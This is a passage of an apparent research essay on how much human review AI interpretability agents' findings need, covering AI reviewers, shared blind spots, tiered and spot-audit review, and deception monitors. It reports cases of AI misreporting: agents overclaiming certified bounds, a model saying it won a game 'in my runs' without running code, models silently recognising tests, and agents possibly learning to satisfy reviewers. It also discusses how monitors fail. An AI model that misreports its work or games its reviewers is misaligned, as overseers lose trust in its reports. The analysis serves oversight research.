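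A reviewer can make good criticisms and still miss the error that invalidates a paper. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a test on 91 author-confirmed errors in 83 published papers. No model tested in 2025 found more than 21.1 percent of them. In another test, changes that made a paper unsound affected AI reviewers' scores no more than superficial edits did. Newer models may well do better. Human peer reviewers also missed most problems in controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, finding only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had inserted.

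A harsh reviewer can also be mistaken for a good one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, AI reviews raised many of the problems that human experts later raised. The agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds of revision. The experts also rejected both papers, but this agreement doesn't show that the agents can tell good papers from bad ones, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdict. In *MLReplicate* (2026), the automated review accepted ten papers by agents, and human reviewers were markedly more critical of them.

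Gusev and Bernal Neira had an agent with no memory of the work review every result their agents produced. In one project, agents reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. Another agent later audited the work and found that the program checking the certificates had accepted steps it should have rejected. The agents repaired the program, withdrew the claim and ended up with 203 bounds. Agents found every error that Gusev and Bernal Neira know of, including this one, before any person had looked. But people have checked only part of the output, so most errors the agents missed would still be unknown.

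### Who evaluates the evaluator

A team that lets an AI reviewer replace some human review needs to know how often the AI is wrong. Having people redo its reviews would take the time it was meant to save. A second AI reviewer could check the first, but someone would then have to evaluate the second. Tan raised this problem in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, admitting that "we also do not know how to evaluate a MechEvalAgent". The project's blog post, *MechEvalAgent* by Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025), lists it as unsolved.

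Human judgement isn't fully reliable either. One of the experts criticised an agent for switching to another model, GPT-2 Medium, without giving a reason, but the code showed that the agent switched only when the first model failed to load. A comparison with human verdicts counts this disagreement against the AI reviewer, even though the AI reviewer was right. Haklay and colleagues found that experts' explanations of published circuits could also be subjective or incomplete, so an agent that departed from them was not necessarily wrong.

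Experts have to check an AI reviewer's work too, but they can evaluate the reviewer once on a sample instead of checking every review. Suppose they spend 220 hours redoing 100 of its reviews. If the reviewer then handles 5,000 findings, the evaluation works out to 2.6 minutes of expert time per finding. The team would have to repeat the evaluation whenever the model behind the reviewer changed, and for new kinds of finding, since an error rate measured on feature labels may not hold for circuits.

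Such evaluations are slow. Experts spent 469 hours on the ratings that Kim and colleagues collected, nearly ten minutes per criticism, and newer models have since come out. To avoid repeating that work, Kim and colleagues built a benchmark that applies the experts' criteria automatically. Anyone who uses it has to trust one more automatic grader, but can at least compare its grades with the experts' original ratings.

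Another approach is to plant errors in sound projects and count how many the AI reviewer finds. Nobody has to judge whether a planted error is real. But people can plant only the errors they think of, and they worry most about mistakes nobody has anticipated.

### What an AI filter gains

An AI reviewer doesn't have to replace people to save them time. It can reject bad findings before anyone sees them.

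Suppose agents produce 100 findings, of which 30 are sound. A researcher with time for nine reviews who picks findings at random will confirm 2.7 on average. Suppose instead that an AI reviewer goes first and rejects 77 percent of the flawed findings and 10 percent of the sound ones. About 16 of the 70 flawed findings and 27 of the 30 sound ones remain. Almost 63 percent of the remaining findings are sound, so the researcher's nine reviews confirm about 5.6 on average. Halving the time each review takes would have about the same effect.

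In general, let p be the share of findings that are sound, and let the filter reject a share f of the flawed findings and a share s of the sound ones. The share of sound findings among those that remain is:

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

The rates in the example are illustrative. MechEvalAgent caught 77 percent of the issues the experts raised, but the study counted issues rather than whole findings, and one project can have several issues. The 10 percent is an assumption. A real filter would also need a rule for which issues justify rejecting a project. More than 90 percent of the projects in the study failed at least one reproducibility item, so rejecting every project with a failed item would leave fewer than 10 percent of them to review.

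A filter helps most when the agents' work is poor. If 80 of the 100 findings were sound, nine random reviews would confirm an average of 7.2 sound findings, and the same filter would raise this only to about 8.5. The gain is also smaller when people can reject flawed findings quickly. For example, a reviewer would not need two hours to doubt a circuit that retains −4.2 percent of the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

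The filter also throws away three sound findings, and nobody will notice unless someone checks the rejects. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie and Ye, 2026) describes a method that limits the share of valid solutions a filter may reject, then removes as many invalid ones as it can. On competition- and research-level problems, it left people with 46 percent fewer invalid solutions to review than voting-based filters did, with the same low rate of wrong rejections. A further cut of that size in the example would leave about 9 flawed findings instead of 16, and nine reviews would confirm an average of 6.8 sound findings.

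Such a gain may be harder to get in interpretability. The "previous-token head" label, for example, is neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid, but a filter has to accept or reject it.

### When the researcher and the reviewer share blind spots

The example assumes that the AI reviewer is equally likely to catch any flawed finding. It will catch fewer flawed findings if it makes the same mistakes as the agent whose work it reviews. Suppose both treat a feature as the cause of a behaviour if it is active whenever the behaviour occurs. The agent will report such features as causes, and the reviewer won't flag the error.

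A finding with a shared flaw looks sound to the AI reviewer, which therefore rejects it only as often as it rejects sound findings, 10 percent of the time. If it still catches 77 percent of the other flawed findings, the results are:

| Share of flawed findings whose flaw the AI reviewer cannot see | Flawed findings left, of 70 | Findings confirmed in nine human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 5.6 |
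| A quarter | 28 | 4.4 |
| Half | 40 | 3.7 |
| Three quarters | 51 | 3.1 |
| All | 63 | 2.7 |

The filter loses almost two thirds of its benefit if the reviewer cannot detect half of the flaws, and it is no better than picking findings at random if the reviewer cannot detect any.

MechEvalAgent's replication test has the same model repeat the experiment in a fresh session. This is a good way to find missing files and undocumented choices, but it can miss errors caused by the model's misconceptions, which are the same in every session.

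An AI filter also has fewer flaws to catch if the agents have already used AI review. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an interpretability system with its own verification agent. When that agent finds a result inadequate, the system combines its feedback with an independent review by GPT-5.4 to decide whether to revise the hypothesis or the experiment. If this works, more of the findings that reach a person will be sound. But the remaining flaws will mostly be ones that AI reviewers don't notice, so another AI review will add little. Agents might also learn to satisfy the reviewer without doing better research.

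Adding more AI reviewers helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how far the errors of nine AI judges coincided. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, where 0 would mean that they were unrelated and 1 that they were identical. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth this many independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

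These nine judges are worth 2.18 independent ones. As the number of judges k grows, this value approaches 1/ρ, so a panel with this correlation ρ could never be worth more than about 2.6 independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1 percent). If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

Using models from different companies helps reduce the errors AI reviewers share, but only partly. Goodfire's third critic can work this way, and Gusev and Bernal Neira had one developer's agents check work by another's. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors.

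Neither panel reviewed research, however. When AI reviewers rerun an experiment, the result doesn't depend on their opinions, so they are less likely to make the same mistake about whether the code works. Shared errors are a bigger risk when the reviewers interpret the result.

In the study by Kim and colleagues, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped by 21 percent in the issues they raised, and pairs of human reviewers by 3 percent. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' issues were ones that no human had raised. A team that already has a human reviewer therefore gains a good deal from adding one AI reviewer, but less from adding a second.

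### Human reviewers under load and with AI advice

The calculations so far assume that human reviewers get every verdict right. Reviewers are less likely to do so if they have too much to review, or if an AI reviewer has already told them its own verdict.

Most of the evidence on reviewers' workload comes from software. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described fatigue from reviewing AI-written code, which led to shallow or missed reviews. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 people. As these reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines. In the same repositories, approval of human-written code fell over the same period. The agents' typical change did not get smaller, so easier work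 is not an obvious explanation. The reviewers may have become careless, or they may have learned which changes they could trust.

More approvals do harm only if they let more bad code through. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looked for this at one company and found no clear sign of it. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after an AI-labelled change than after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests that they were busier overall. This is weak evidence because the data did not link fixes to the changes that caused them. It also carries over poorly to interpretability, because a wrong account of a circuit can go unnoticed for years, whereas bad code often fails in use and someone notices.

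AI advice can affect people's judgement much more strongly. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings suggested by an AI system. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. In those cases, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

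The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work. This matters in interpretability because a reviewer who doubts an AI verdict may have to rerun an experiment to show that it is wrong.

Nine findings that pass the AI filter include about 3.4 flawed ones. Suppose a reviewer normally misses 18 percent of flawed findings but 55 percent after an AI reviewer has approved them, figures borrowed from the experienced radiologists. Then 1.8 flawed findings get through, compared with 0.6 if the reviewer had ignored the AI's approval, and one in four confirmed findings would be wrong instead of one in ten. With no filter, 1.1 of the 3.8 confirmed findings would be wrong, which is only slightly worse. The filter would still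 let the researcher confirm twice as many sound findings, but each confirmation would be hardly more trustworthy than without it.

Better presentation can save reviewers time while leaving the judgment to them. *HANSEL* (2026) tested a tool that shows people selected evidence for an answer that an AI agent found on the web, and people checked answers more efficiently with it. When the agent was wrong, they submitted the correct answer 67.9 percent of the time with the tool and 60.7 percent without it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster. It also made them more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Neither study clearly showed that people became better at catching mistakes.

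A team can protect its human reviewers' independence by having them reach a verdict before they see the AI reviewer's comments. This isn't enough when the AI reviewer filters findings first, because the human reviewers know that everything they receive has already passed. The team could mix in some rejected findings without labeling them. This would give the reviewers a reason to stay alert and might let them recover some sound findings that the filter rejected, but they would also spend time on work the filter was supposed to spare them.

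## Spending review time according to the cost of a mistake

A researcher who can review nine findings a week has to choose which ones to review. The calculations so far use 2.2 hours of review time for every finding, but some errors would do far more harm than others. If most errors would do little harm, a team can skip most reviews, and human review limits the speedup much less.

### When a review is worth its cost

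Let p be the chance that a finding is wrong and d the chance that a review would catch the error. Let L be the loss if someone uses the finding while it is wrong, and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, the team pays c and still loses p(1 − d)L on average, because reviewers miss some errors. The review is therefore worth doing when:

p × d × L > c

If p is 0.3, d is 0.8 and a review takes 2.2 hours, a full review is worthwhile when an error would waste more than 2.2 / (0.3 × 0.8), or about 9 researcher hours. If reviewers also reject some sound findings, c should include the value of those findings, which raises the threshold.

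The threshold depends heavily on p and d. The right-hand column below uses the reviewer from the earlier example who misses 55 percent of errors after an AI reviewer has approved the findings.

| Chance that the finding is wrong | Break-even loss if review catches 80% of errors | Break-even loss if review catches 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55 hours | 98 hours |
| 30% | 9 hours | 16 hours |
| 70% | 4 hours | 7 hours |

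Nobody knows p precisely for interpretability agents, and for circuits it may be high. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether circuit-level evidence holds up under defensible changes to the analysis. The evidence flipped at a rate of 73 percent. Fixing the metric, the most influential single choice, lowered that rate by only 14 percentage points. A reviewer who checks only the agent's own analysis can therefore approve a conclusion that another reasonable analysis would overturn, although a flip doesn't show which analysis was right.

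A team can also choose a quicker check. Suppose a reviewer spends 10 minutes trying a finding on a few new examples and catches 30 percent of errors. With p at 0.3, this check saves time on average if an error would waste more than about 2 hours. A full review takes two hours longer and catches another 50 percent of errors, so it is the better choice only if an error would waste more than about 14 hours. The rule therefore assigns no individual check to findings below the first threshold, a quick check to those between the two, and a full review to the rest.

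If more findings pass the test than anyone has time to review, the researcher should rank them by p × d × L / c, the expected saving per hour of review, and review them in that order until time runs out.

Suppose agents produce 50 findings in a week. An error would waste 400 hours in each of two findings, 40 hours in each of eight, and 2 hours in each of the other forty. Fully reviewing nine findings picked at random would save 52 hours on average. Fully reviewing the top nine in the ranking would save 259 hours, which is 90 percent of what reviewing all 50 would save. Ranking helps this much only because the losses are so unequal. If every error wasted the same amount of time and every finding were equally likely to be wrong, ranking would save no more time than picking at random.

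If only the top ten findings in this example got a full review, review time would average 0.44 hours per finding, and the maximum speedup would rise from about tenfold to about fiftyfold.

### Five uses of one finding

The harm from an error depends mostly on what people do with the finding. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) suggests deciding how closely to review software by asking what happens when it breaks, how long it will be in use, and how many people need to understand it. These questions also work for interpretability findings.

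An agent might label a feature "deception" because it fires when a model says something false. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's methods, lists features found in Claude Mythos Preview with similar labels, such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". The losses below are illustrative, and the savings again assume that p is 0.3 and d is 0.8.

| Use of the feature | Loss if the label is wrong | Expected saving from a full review | Review it warrants |
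|---|---|---|---|
| Label for browsing | 6 minutes | 1.4 minutes | Spot audits only |
| Lead for the next experiment | 8 hours | 1.9 hours | Quick check |
| Published claim | 200 hours | 48 hours | Full review and a second analysis |
| Monitor in a product | 2,000 hours | 480 hours | Full review and tests on realistic traffic |
| Evidence for releasing a model | Too large to count in hours | Too large to count in hours | Several independent reviews |

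Someone browsing a catalogue of features will look at a feature's examples and soon notice if its label is wrong. Checking each label in advance would take much longer than the few minutes it saves.

A researcher who designs an experiment around the feature could lose a day if it has been misinterpreted. The most likely mistake is that the feature responds to the topic of deception, and fires as strongly on a spy novel as on a lie the model tells. Ten minutes of testing it on fiction, sarcasm and honest discussion of lying would often reveal this.

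Once the claim is published, other groups may build on it. If the claim is wrong and five groups each spend 40 hours building on it, they lose 200 hours in total. A full review should cover the code, the rerun, the conclusion and its scope, and someone should repeat the analysis with different but equally defensible choices. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, also recommend blind reviews with negative controls. In this case, experts would judge the deception feature alongside randomly chosen features without knowing which was which. If they also found signs of deception in the random features, their approval of the deception feature would be weak evidence that it represents deception.

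For a monitor, how often the feature is wrong in use matters more than what it means. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations contain deception, and the feature catches 80 of them but also fires on 1 percent of honest conversations. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be genuine. A reviewer who had confirmed the label on a balanced set of lies and truths would not have seen this problem.

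Developers already monitor models' internal activity. According to *Section 4b*, part of an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card (the developer's report of its tests of the model), Anthropic used features for deception and other concepts to monitor samples of the model's training transcripts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a monitor in a public product. A probe, a simple classifier that reads internal activity, screens all of Fable 5.1's traffic for signs of cyber-related use. It passes whatever it flags to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation, so the probe can raise many false alarms without blocking a user each time.

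High-stakes uses are also limited in number. A company releases a few models a year and runs a limited set of monitors, however many findings its agents produce. If agents become ten times faster, the catalogue of features may grow tenfold, but the number of release decisions need not grow. Demand for the most time-consuming reviews therefore grows more slowly than the agents' output, unless teams put ten times as much evidence into each decision.

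### Interpretability evidence in decisions to release a model

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for these two models describes using interpretability where a mistake would matter most. The company had to judge whether its behavioural tests were reliable, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. It gave a Claude-based investigator a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's internal activity at one point in a text into a written description. The investigator went through transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning and looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what it said.

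In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and said that its second version won decisively "in my runs", although it could not run code in that session. The tool's descriptions of the model's internal activity at that point included "never actually ran it in the session". In other transcripts, the model appeared to recognise a test without saying so.

The investigator produced more findings than people would read individually, so Claude grouped them into patterns of behaviour. People reviewed the groups and the flagged behaviours, and Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern. This is already a form of tiered review at the highest stakes, and it depends on Claude grouping the findings well. If Claude had put one alarming finding into a group of harmless ones, a reviewer could have approved the group without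 seeing that finding. Anthropic did not report the number of findings or an error rate for the grouping.

The right amount of review also depends on how likely the finding is to change the decision. If a wrong release would cost a billion dollars and the finding has a 1 percent chance of changing the decision, L is 10 million dollars. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives interpretability a supporting role of this kind. Anthropic thinks its earlier models had no hidden harmful goals mainly because long use would have revealed warning signs, and it says it is "further reassured" by a limited amount of interpretability work.

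Small weights can be misleading if several pieces of evidence share a flaw. Ten findings from one sparse autoencoder may each seem too minor to deserve a long review, but a fault in the autoencoder would affect all of them. For a release decision, a team should estimate L for the whole group of findings that depend on the same tool.

Deadlines can also leave too little time for the review that the stakes warrant. Anthropic set aside 24 hours for an alignment review before it deployed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for widespread internal use. The team included people from interpretability, according to *Section 4a* of the same outside summary. One person working all 24 hours could complete only about ten full reviews, so most of the evidence would have to be ready and checked beforehand.

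### Spot audits of the lower tiers

A team that doesn't review individual labels still needs to know roughly how many are wrong. It can find out with a spot audit, in which people review a random sample.

If a share e of the findings in a tier is wrong, n random checks will find no errors with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 10 percent, 30 checks would find no errors only about 4 percent of the time, so a team that finds none in 30 checks can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 10 percent. Finding none in 60 checks puts the rate below about 5 percent, and finding none in 300 puts it below 1 percent. The upper limit is approximately 3/n.

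If the sample is random, these figures hardly depend on the size of the tier, so 30 checks are as informative about 50,000 findings as about 500. At 2.2 hours each, 30 checks take 66 hours. That is more than three weeks of one researcher's review time, but in a tier of 5,000 it is less than a minute per finding. Spot audits therefore weaken the argument from Amdahl's law more than quicker reviews would, because agents can produce more findings without adding hours of human work.

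These limits assume that the reviewer recognises every error. If reviewers catch only 80 percent of errors, 30 clean checks put the true error rate below about 12 percent. With the 10-minute check from the earlier example, which catches 30 percent of errors, the limit rises to about 32 percent. An audit therefore needs careful reviews, even of findings that wouldn't warrant one individually.

A clean audit is also unlikely if agents overclaim as often as studies of their work suggest. Three errors in 30 checks would give an estimated error rate of 10 percent, with a 95 percent upper limit of about 24 percent. Such a rate may be acceptable only for browsing. The team has to decide in advance what error rate it will tolerate, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the audit finds. It also has to repeat the audit when the agents change.

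### Correcting AI verdicts with a human sample

An AI reviewer can give a verdict on every finding, but its average verdict will be biased if it is too lenient or too strict. People's verdicts on a small sample are more trustworthy but leave a wide margin of error. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines the two by taking the average of the AI's verdicts and subtracting the AI's average error, which it estimates from the sample that people have checked.

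Let f be the AI reviewer's verdict on a finding, with 1 for flawed and 0 for sound, and let Y be the human verdict. People review n findings, and another N findings have only an AI verdict. The estimated share of flawed findings is:

estimate = (average of f over the N findings) − (average of f − Y over the n findings)

If the AI reviewer passes too many flawed findings, f − Y is negative on average and the estimate goes up. The 95 percent confidence interval is:

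estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N)

Because N is large, the second term under the root is tiny, so the width depends mainly on how much f − Y varies. That variation is small when the AI reviewer and the people usually agree.

Suppose an AI reviewer flags 20 percent of 5,000 findings, and people review another 100 chosen at random. Of these 100, the AI reviewer passes 10 that people reject and flags 2 that they accept. The average of f − Y is (2 − 10)/100, or −8 percent, so the corrected estimate of the share people would reject is 28 percent, with a margin of error of 6.7 percentage points. The human verdicts alone would also give 28 percent, but with a margin of 8.8 points. To reach 6.7 points without the AI verdicts, people would have to review about 73 more findings, which would take another 160 hours.

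*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the method to AI judges with yes-or-no verdicts and proves that the estimate is unbiased at any sample size. A bad AI reviewer therefore doesn't bias the result, but it can widen the interval. If the two sides in the example disagreed on 30 findings instead of 12, the margin would grow to 10.7 points, and the team would do better to ignore the AI verdicts. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the predictions more weight the better they are.

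*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the predictions have to come from a model that hasn't learned from the same data. If a team adjusts its AI reviewer until it agrees with the experts on 100 findings, the reviewer will look more accurate on those findings than it really is, so the team needs a fresh sample to estimate the reviewer's errors.

The method estimates how many findings in a tier are flawed, but it doesn't identify them. A team can use the estimate to judge whether a catalogue is good enough for browsing, or whether a whole tier needs more review. Someone who wants to use a particular finding for something important still needs to have it checked.

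### Tiered code review at Meta

Software companies have tried tiered review on a large scale. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) describe a problem at Meta that interpretability teams also expect. The number of code changes per developer rose by 51 percent in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and the average change roughly doubled in length. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

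Meta responded with RADAR, a system that approves low-risk changes automatically and sends the rest to people. Most changes have to pass three layers of checks. Fixed rules first exclude sensitive areas, such as code subject to financial-reporting law. A machine-learning model called the Diff Risk Score then predicts how likely the change is to cause a failure in a live product. Finally, a language model reads the change and approves it only if every part is of a known safe type and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

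The limits depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the change. By default, a change written by a person qualifies only if its score is among the safest 5 percent. The usual limit for AI-written changes is the safest 20 percent, rising to 50 percent for established AI tasks with a good safety record. To qualify at all, such a task must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, and people must rarely have reversed its changes.

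RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 of them into use. These changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the usual rate, and developers reversed them a third as often as other changes. The median time in review was 35 percent shorter than for changes that people reviewed.

The low incident rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because RADAR picks the safest changes, which should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random, so nobody knows how many incidents human reviewers would have prevented among the same changes. The results do show that Meta could find a large group of changes in which errors were rare and did little harm, and stop spending people's time on those changes.

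Interpretability teams would find this harder to copy. Meta can train its risk score on past incidents, but wrong interpretability findings seldom cause visible incidents, so a team would have few examples to learn from when judging which findings are risky. Spot audits could supply some examples, though each audit would take 2.2 hours.

A team that doesn't plan its tiers of review may still end up with some work reviewed and some not. Osmani reports data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that measures software teams. As their teams moved from low to high use of AI, merges without any review rose by 31.3 percent, which Osmani attributes to reviewers being unable to keep up. Faros sells products to such teams and so has an interest in alarming them, but Osmani's explanation is plausible. When reviewers fall behind in this way, findings go unreviewed because they arrived in a busy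 week, regardless of how much harm an error would do.

### Published schemes in interpretability

As of early December 2026, no interpretability group appears to have published a scheme that bases the amount of human review each finding gets on how serious an error would be. Three publications come close.

Sanchez and Yu propose five tiers of evidence for interpretation methods, from basic accuracy to predictions that later experiments confirm. They argue that experts can no longer review outputs one by one, so they suggest grouping similar outputs and concentrating on high-risk cases. But they use the tiers to grade methods, and a reliable method can still produce a wrong finding. Even their best example, a method that finds interactions between genes, only partly meets their standard for expert review, because it can produce more candidate interactions than biologists can examine.

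*When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (2026) labels each of its mathematical statements with its review status. One mark means an independent reviewer has confirmed the proof, and another means the reviewer has raised a point that is still open. Readers can see from the labels what has been checked, but not how much checking a given use would require.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) links the amount of review to the stakes. It proposes that authors who can't publish their evidence for a safety claim should show it to reviewers in confidence. One reviewer may be enough for harmless material, but evidence involving deception, cyberattacks or certain other dangers would need a panel of five to seven people. A claim about a deception feature could therefore require the full panel. The proposal is for one machine-learning conference,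 though, and would not help a laboratory decide which of its own agents' findings to check.

### Findings that move to a higher-stakes use

Review tiers fail if a finding reviewed for a low-stakes use is later put to a higher-stakes one. For example, an agent labels a feature "deception" for a catalogue, and nobody checks the label because the catalogue is only for browsing. A month later, a researcher searches the catalogue for a feature to use in a monitor, finds this one, and can't tell that its label was never reviewed.

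Meta similarly expanded the use of its risk score. The company built the score to let low-risk changes through during code freezes, when most changes have to wait. The score now supports about 20 features, including the decision to waive human review altogether. A score that is good enough for its original purpose may be too weak for a later one.

The possibility of drift can change the original decision. Suppose a browsing label has a 1 percent chance of ending up, without further review, in a monitor where an error would lose 2,000 hours. This adds 20 hours to the expected loss, well above the 9-hour threshold. Under the decision rule, every label in the catalogue would then deserve a full review.

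A team can avoid this by requiring a new review before a finding is put to a higher-stakes use. Each finding would carry a record of what people have checked and the highest-stakes use they approved it for. If 20 of 1,000 labels eventually need a new review, those reviews take 44 hours, compared with 2,200 hours for reviewing every label at the start. The disadvantage is that researchers have to wait for the review just when they need the finding.

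Such a trigger can be missed. People may not notice when a use changes gradually, and an agent that reads the catalogue may treat every label as a fact. It is safer to build the rule into the software, so that a monitor can't load a feature whose record lacks the right approval. The rule also has to cover dependencies. If a published claim depends on three unreviewed labels, a review of the claim has to include those labels.

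### The time and judgement that sorting takes

Someone has to estimate the stakes of each finding before sorting them. If each estimate takes five minutes, sorting the 50 findings in the earlier example uses more than 4 of the researcher's 20 hours and leaves time for seven full reviews instead of nine. Those seven would still save 240 hours, compared with 52 for nine reviews chosen at random. Sorting is worth the time as long as the differences in stakes are large and a person can see them quickly.

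A team can set the level of review more easily for each use than for each finding. It can decide once that anything in a product monitor gets a full review, and the person who builds the monitor then knows what to do. Agents can also help with the sorting. Before looking at incoming changes to open-source projects, Osmani has coding agents sort them. But an interpretability agent should not estimate its own chance of being wrong, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their results.

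People also have reasons to put findings in too low a tier, since a lower tier means less work and faster publication. The NeurIPS proposal treats such gaming as a central danger of any tiered system and would let reviewers challenge the authors' choice of tier. A laboratory could similarly use its spot audits to check whether each sampled finding was in the right tier.

Even honest sorting makes mistakes. At one setting, Meta's risk score flags 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. A flagged change is then more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, so the score is very useful, but it still misses 40 percent of the harmful changes.

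### Rare errors with serious consequences

A spot audit can easily miss an error that is rare but disastrous. If one finding in a thousand has such an error, 30 random checks have a 3 percent chance of including one. A team would need about 3,000 checks for a 95 percent chance. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026), which is about testing AI products, argues that passing every test is evidence that failures are absent only if the testers can justify how they chose the cases and how those cases relate to actual use.

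Rare errors can account for most of the expected loss. If one finding in a thousand contains an error that would waste 10,000 hours, the expected loss is 10 hours per finding, and a review that catches 80 percent of these errors saves an average of 8 hours per finding. Fully reviewing every finding would then be worthwhile if each review took less than 8 hours, even if all the other errors were harmless.

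Reviewers can sample more heavily where an error would do the most damage. For the deception feature, a reviewer might concentrate on conversations where a missed lie could hurt someone, even if they are a small part of the traffic. This improves the odds of catching an error only for dangers that someone has already thought of.

Limiting what an unreviewed finding can affect works better, because it doesn't require anyone to predict the error. If labels made for browsing can't be used in a monitor or a release decision, the worst an error can do is waste some researchers' time, and reviewing a sample of 30 is enough. Meta's RADAR limits the damage by capping the number of automatic changes per day from each AI task, holding approved AI-written changes for a while so that a person can still reject them, and letting engineers pause a task that has caused an incident.

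These limits depend on being able to undo a mistake. A laboratory can correct a label or switch off a monitor, but once it has released a model's weights to the public, it can't take them back.

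## Using findings that nobody has checked

In the earlier example, agents produced 50 findings a week and a researcher could review nine. Some of the other 41 may still be worth using as leads for the next experiment, although the argument from Amdahl's law assumes they are worthless until someone reviews them.

Suppose a correct lead saves 4 hours of searching, and a wrong one wastes 1 hour before the next experiment exposes it. If 70 percent of leads are correct, using them without review saves an average of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.5 hours per lead. If a wrong lead instead wastes 20 hours before anyone notices, each lead loses an average of 3.2 hours. The leads are equally reliable in both cases, so the difference comes from how long an error goes unnoticed.

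### Deep and shallow validation debt

Goodfire's researchers think validation debt, their term for agent output awaiting human checks, does more harm in software than in experiments. A coding agent can write a whole application that nobody on the team understands. The team then struggles to fix or extend the code, so they ask the agent to make the next change too, and they understand even less of the result. Goodfire calls this debt "deep". It calls the debt from experiments "shallow", because a researcher can work on related questions before reading the results.

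Goodfire's point that unread experiments don't block other work holds as long as the results stay unread. A finding that nobody has checked can mislead once a person or another agent relies on its conclusion, and Goodfire's point leaves open how often that happens. A finding that is shallow debt at first can become deep debt later, when a second experiment starts from it.

### Thousands of separate labels

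Feature labels fit Goodfire's description best. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that its software could label 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for about $1,300. If a person spent ten minutes checking each label, the work would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. Researchers who browse features on Neuronpedia, a public website that collects them, are therefore mostly reading labels that no person has checked.

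A wrong label on one feature doesn't make the next label wrong, so someone who looks up a single feature risks only that feature's error. Conclusions about many features are less protected, because the same software writes all the labels. If it mislabels a certain kind of feature, it will mislabel thousands of them in the same way, and a count of how many features concern a given topic could be badly off.

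### The SPAR study of automatic labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne measured how often such labels fail, in a project for the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR). They labelled the first 50 features from one layer of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2 with Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling library. Delphi prompts a language model to describe the pattern in passages on which a feature fires. Parkhamchuk and Payne wanted each label to cover most of the feature's activity, fit into one or two sentences, survive attempts to disprove it, have a clear scope and mention any clear effect the feature has on Gemma-2's output.

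Nineteen of the 50 labels (38 percent) failed at least one of these criteria:

| Fault | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Described the input when the feature is really about what the model will produce next | 7 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |

One of the two false labels said a feature detected "short substrings", but the feature responded to pieces of text ending in "u". One of the unclear labels used 89 words for an idea that fits in 14. Someone browsing could tolerate a long-winded label, so the share that would mislead a reader is closer to a third. The sample is also small, with 50 features from a single layer. Even if it had been random, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 25 to 50 percent.

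Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to do better. It could write passages to test a guess, look at a feature's weaker activity, and steer the model by turning the feature up or down to see how the output changed. They also asked for labels from human experts, who used Neuronpedia to try their own prompts and steer the model.

To score a label, they gave it to a language model along with some passages. For the detection score, the model had to say which passages would activate the feature. For the fuzzing score, it saw passages with certain words highlighted and had to say whether the highlights marked the words that activated the feature. The third score used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. All three methods had scores for 27 features:

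| Who wrote the label | Overall | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Features on which it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
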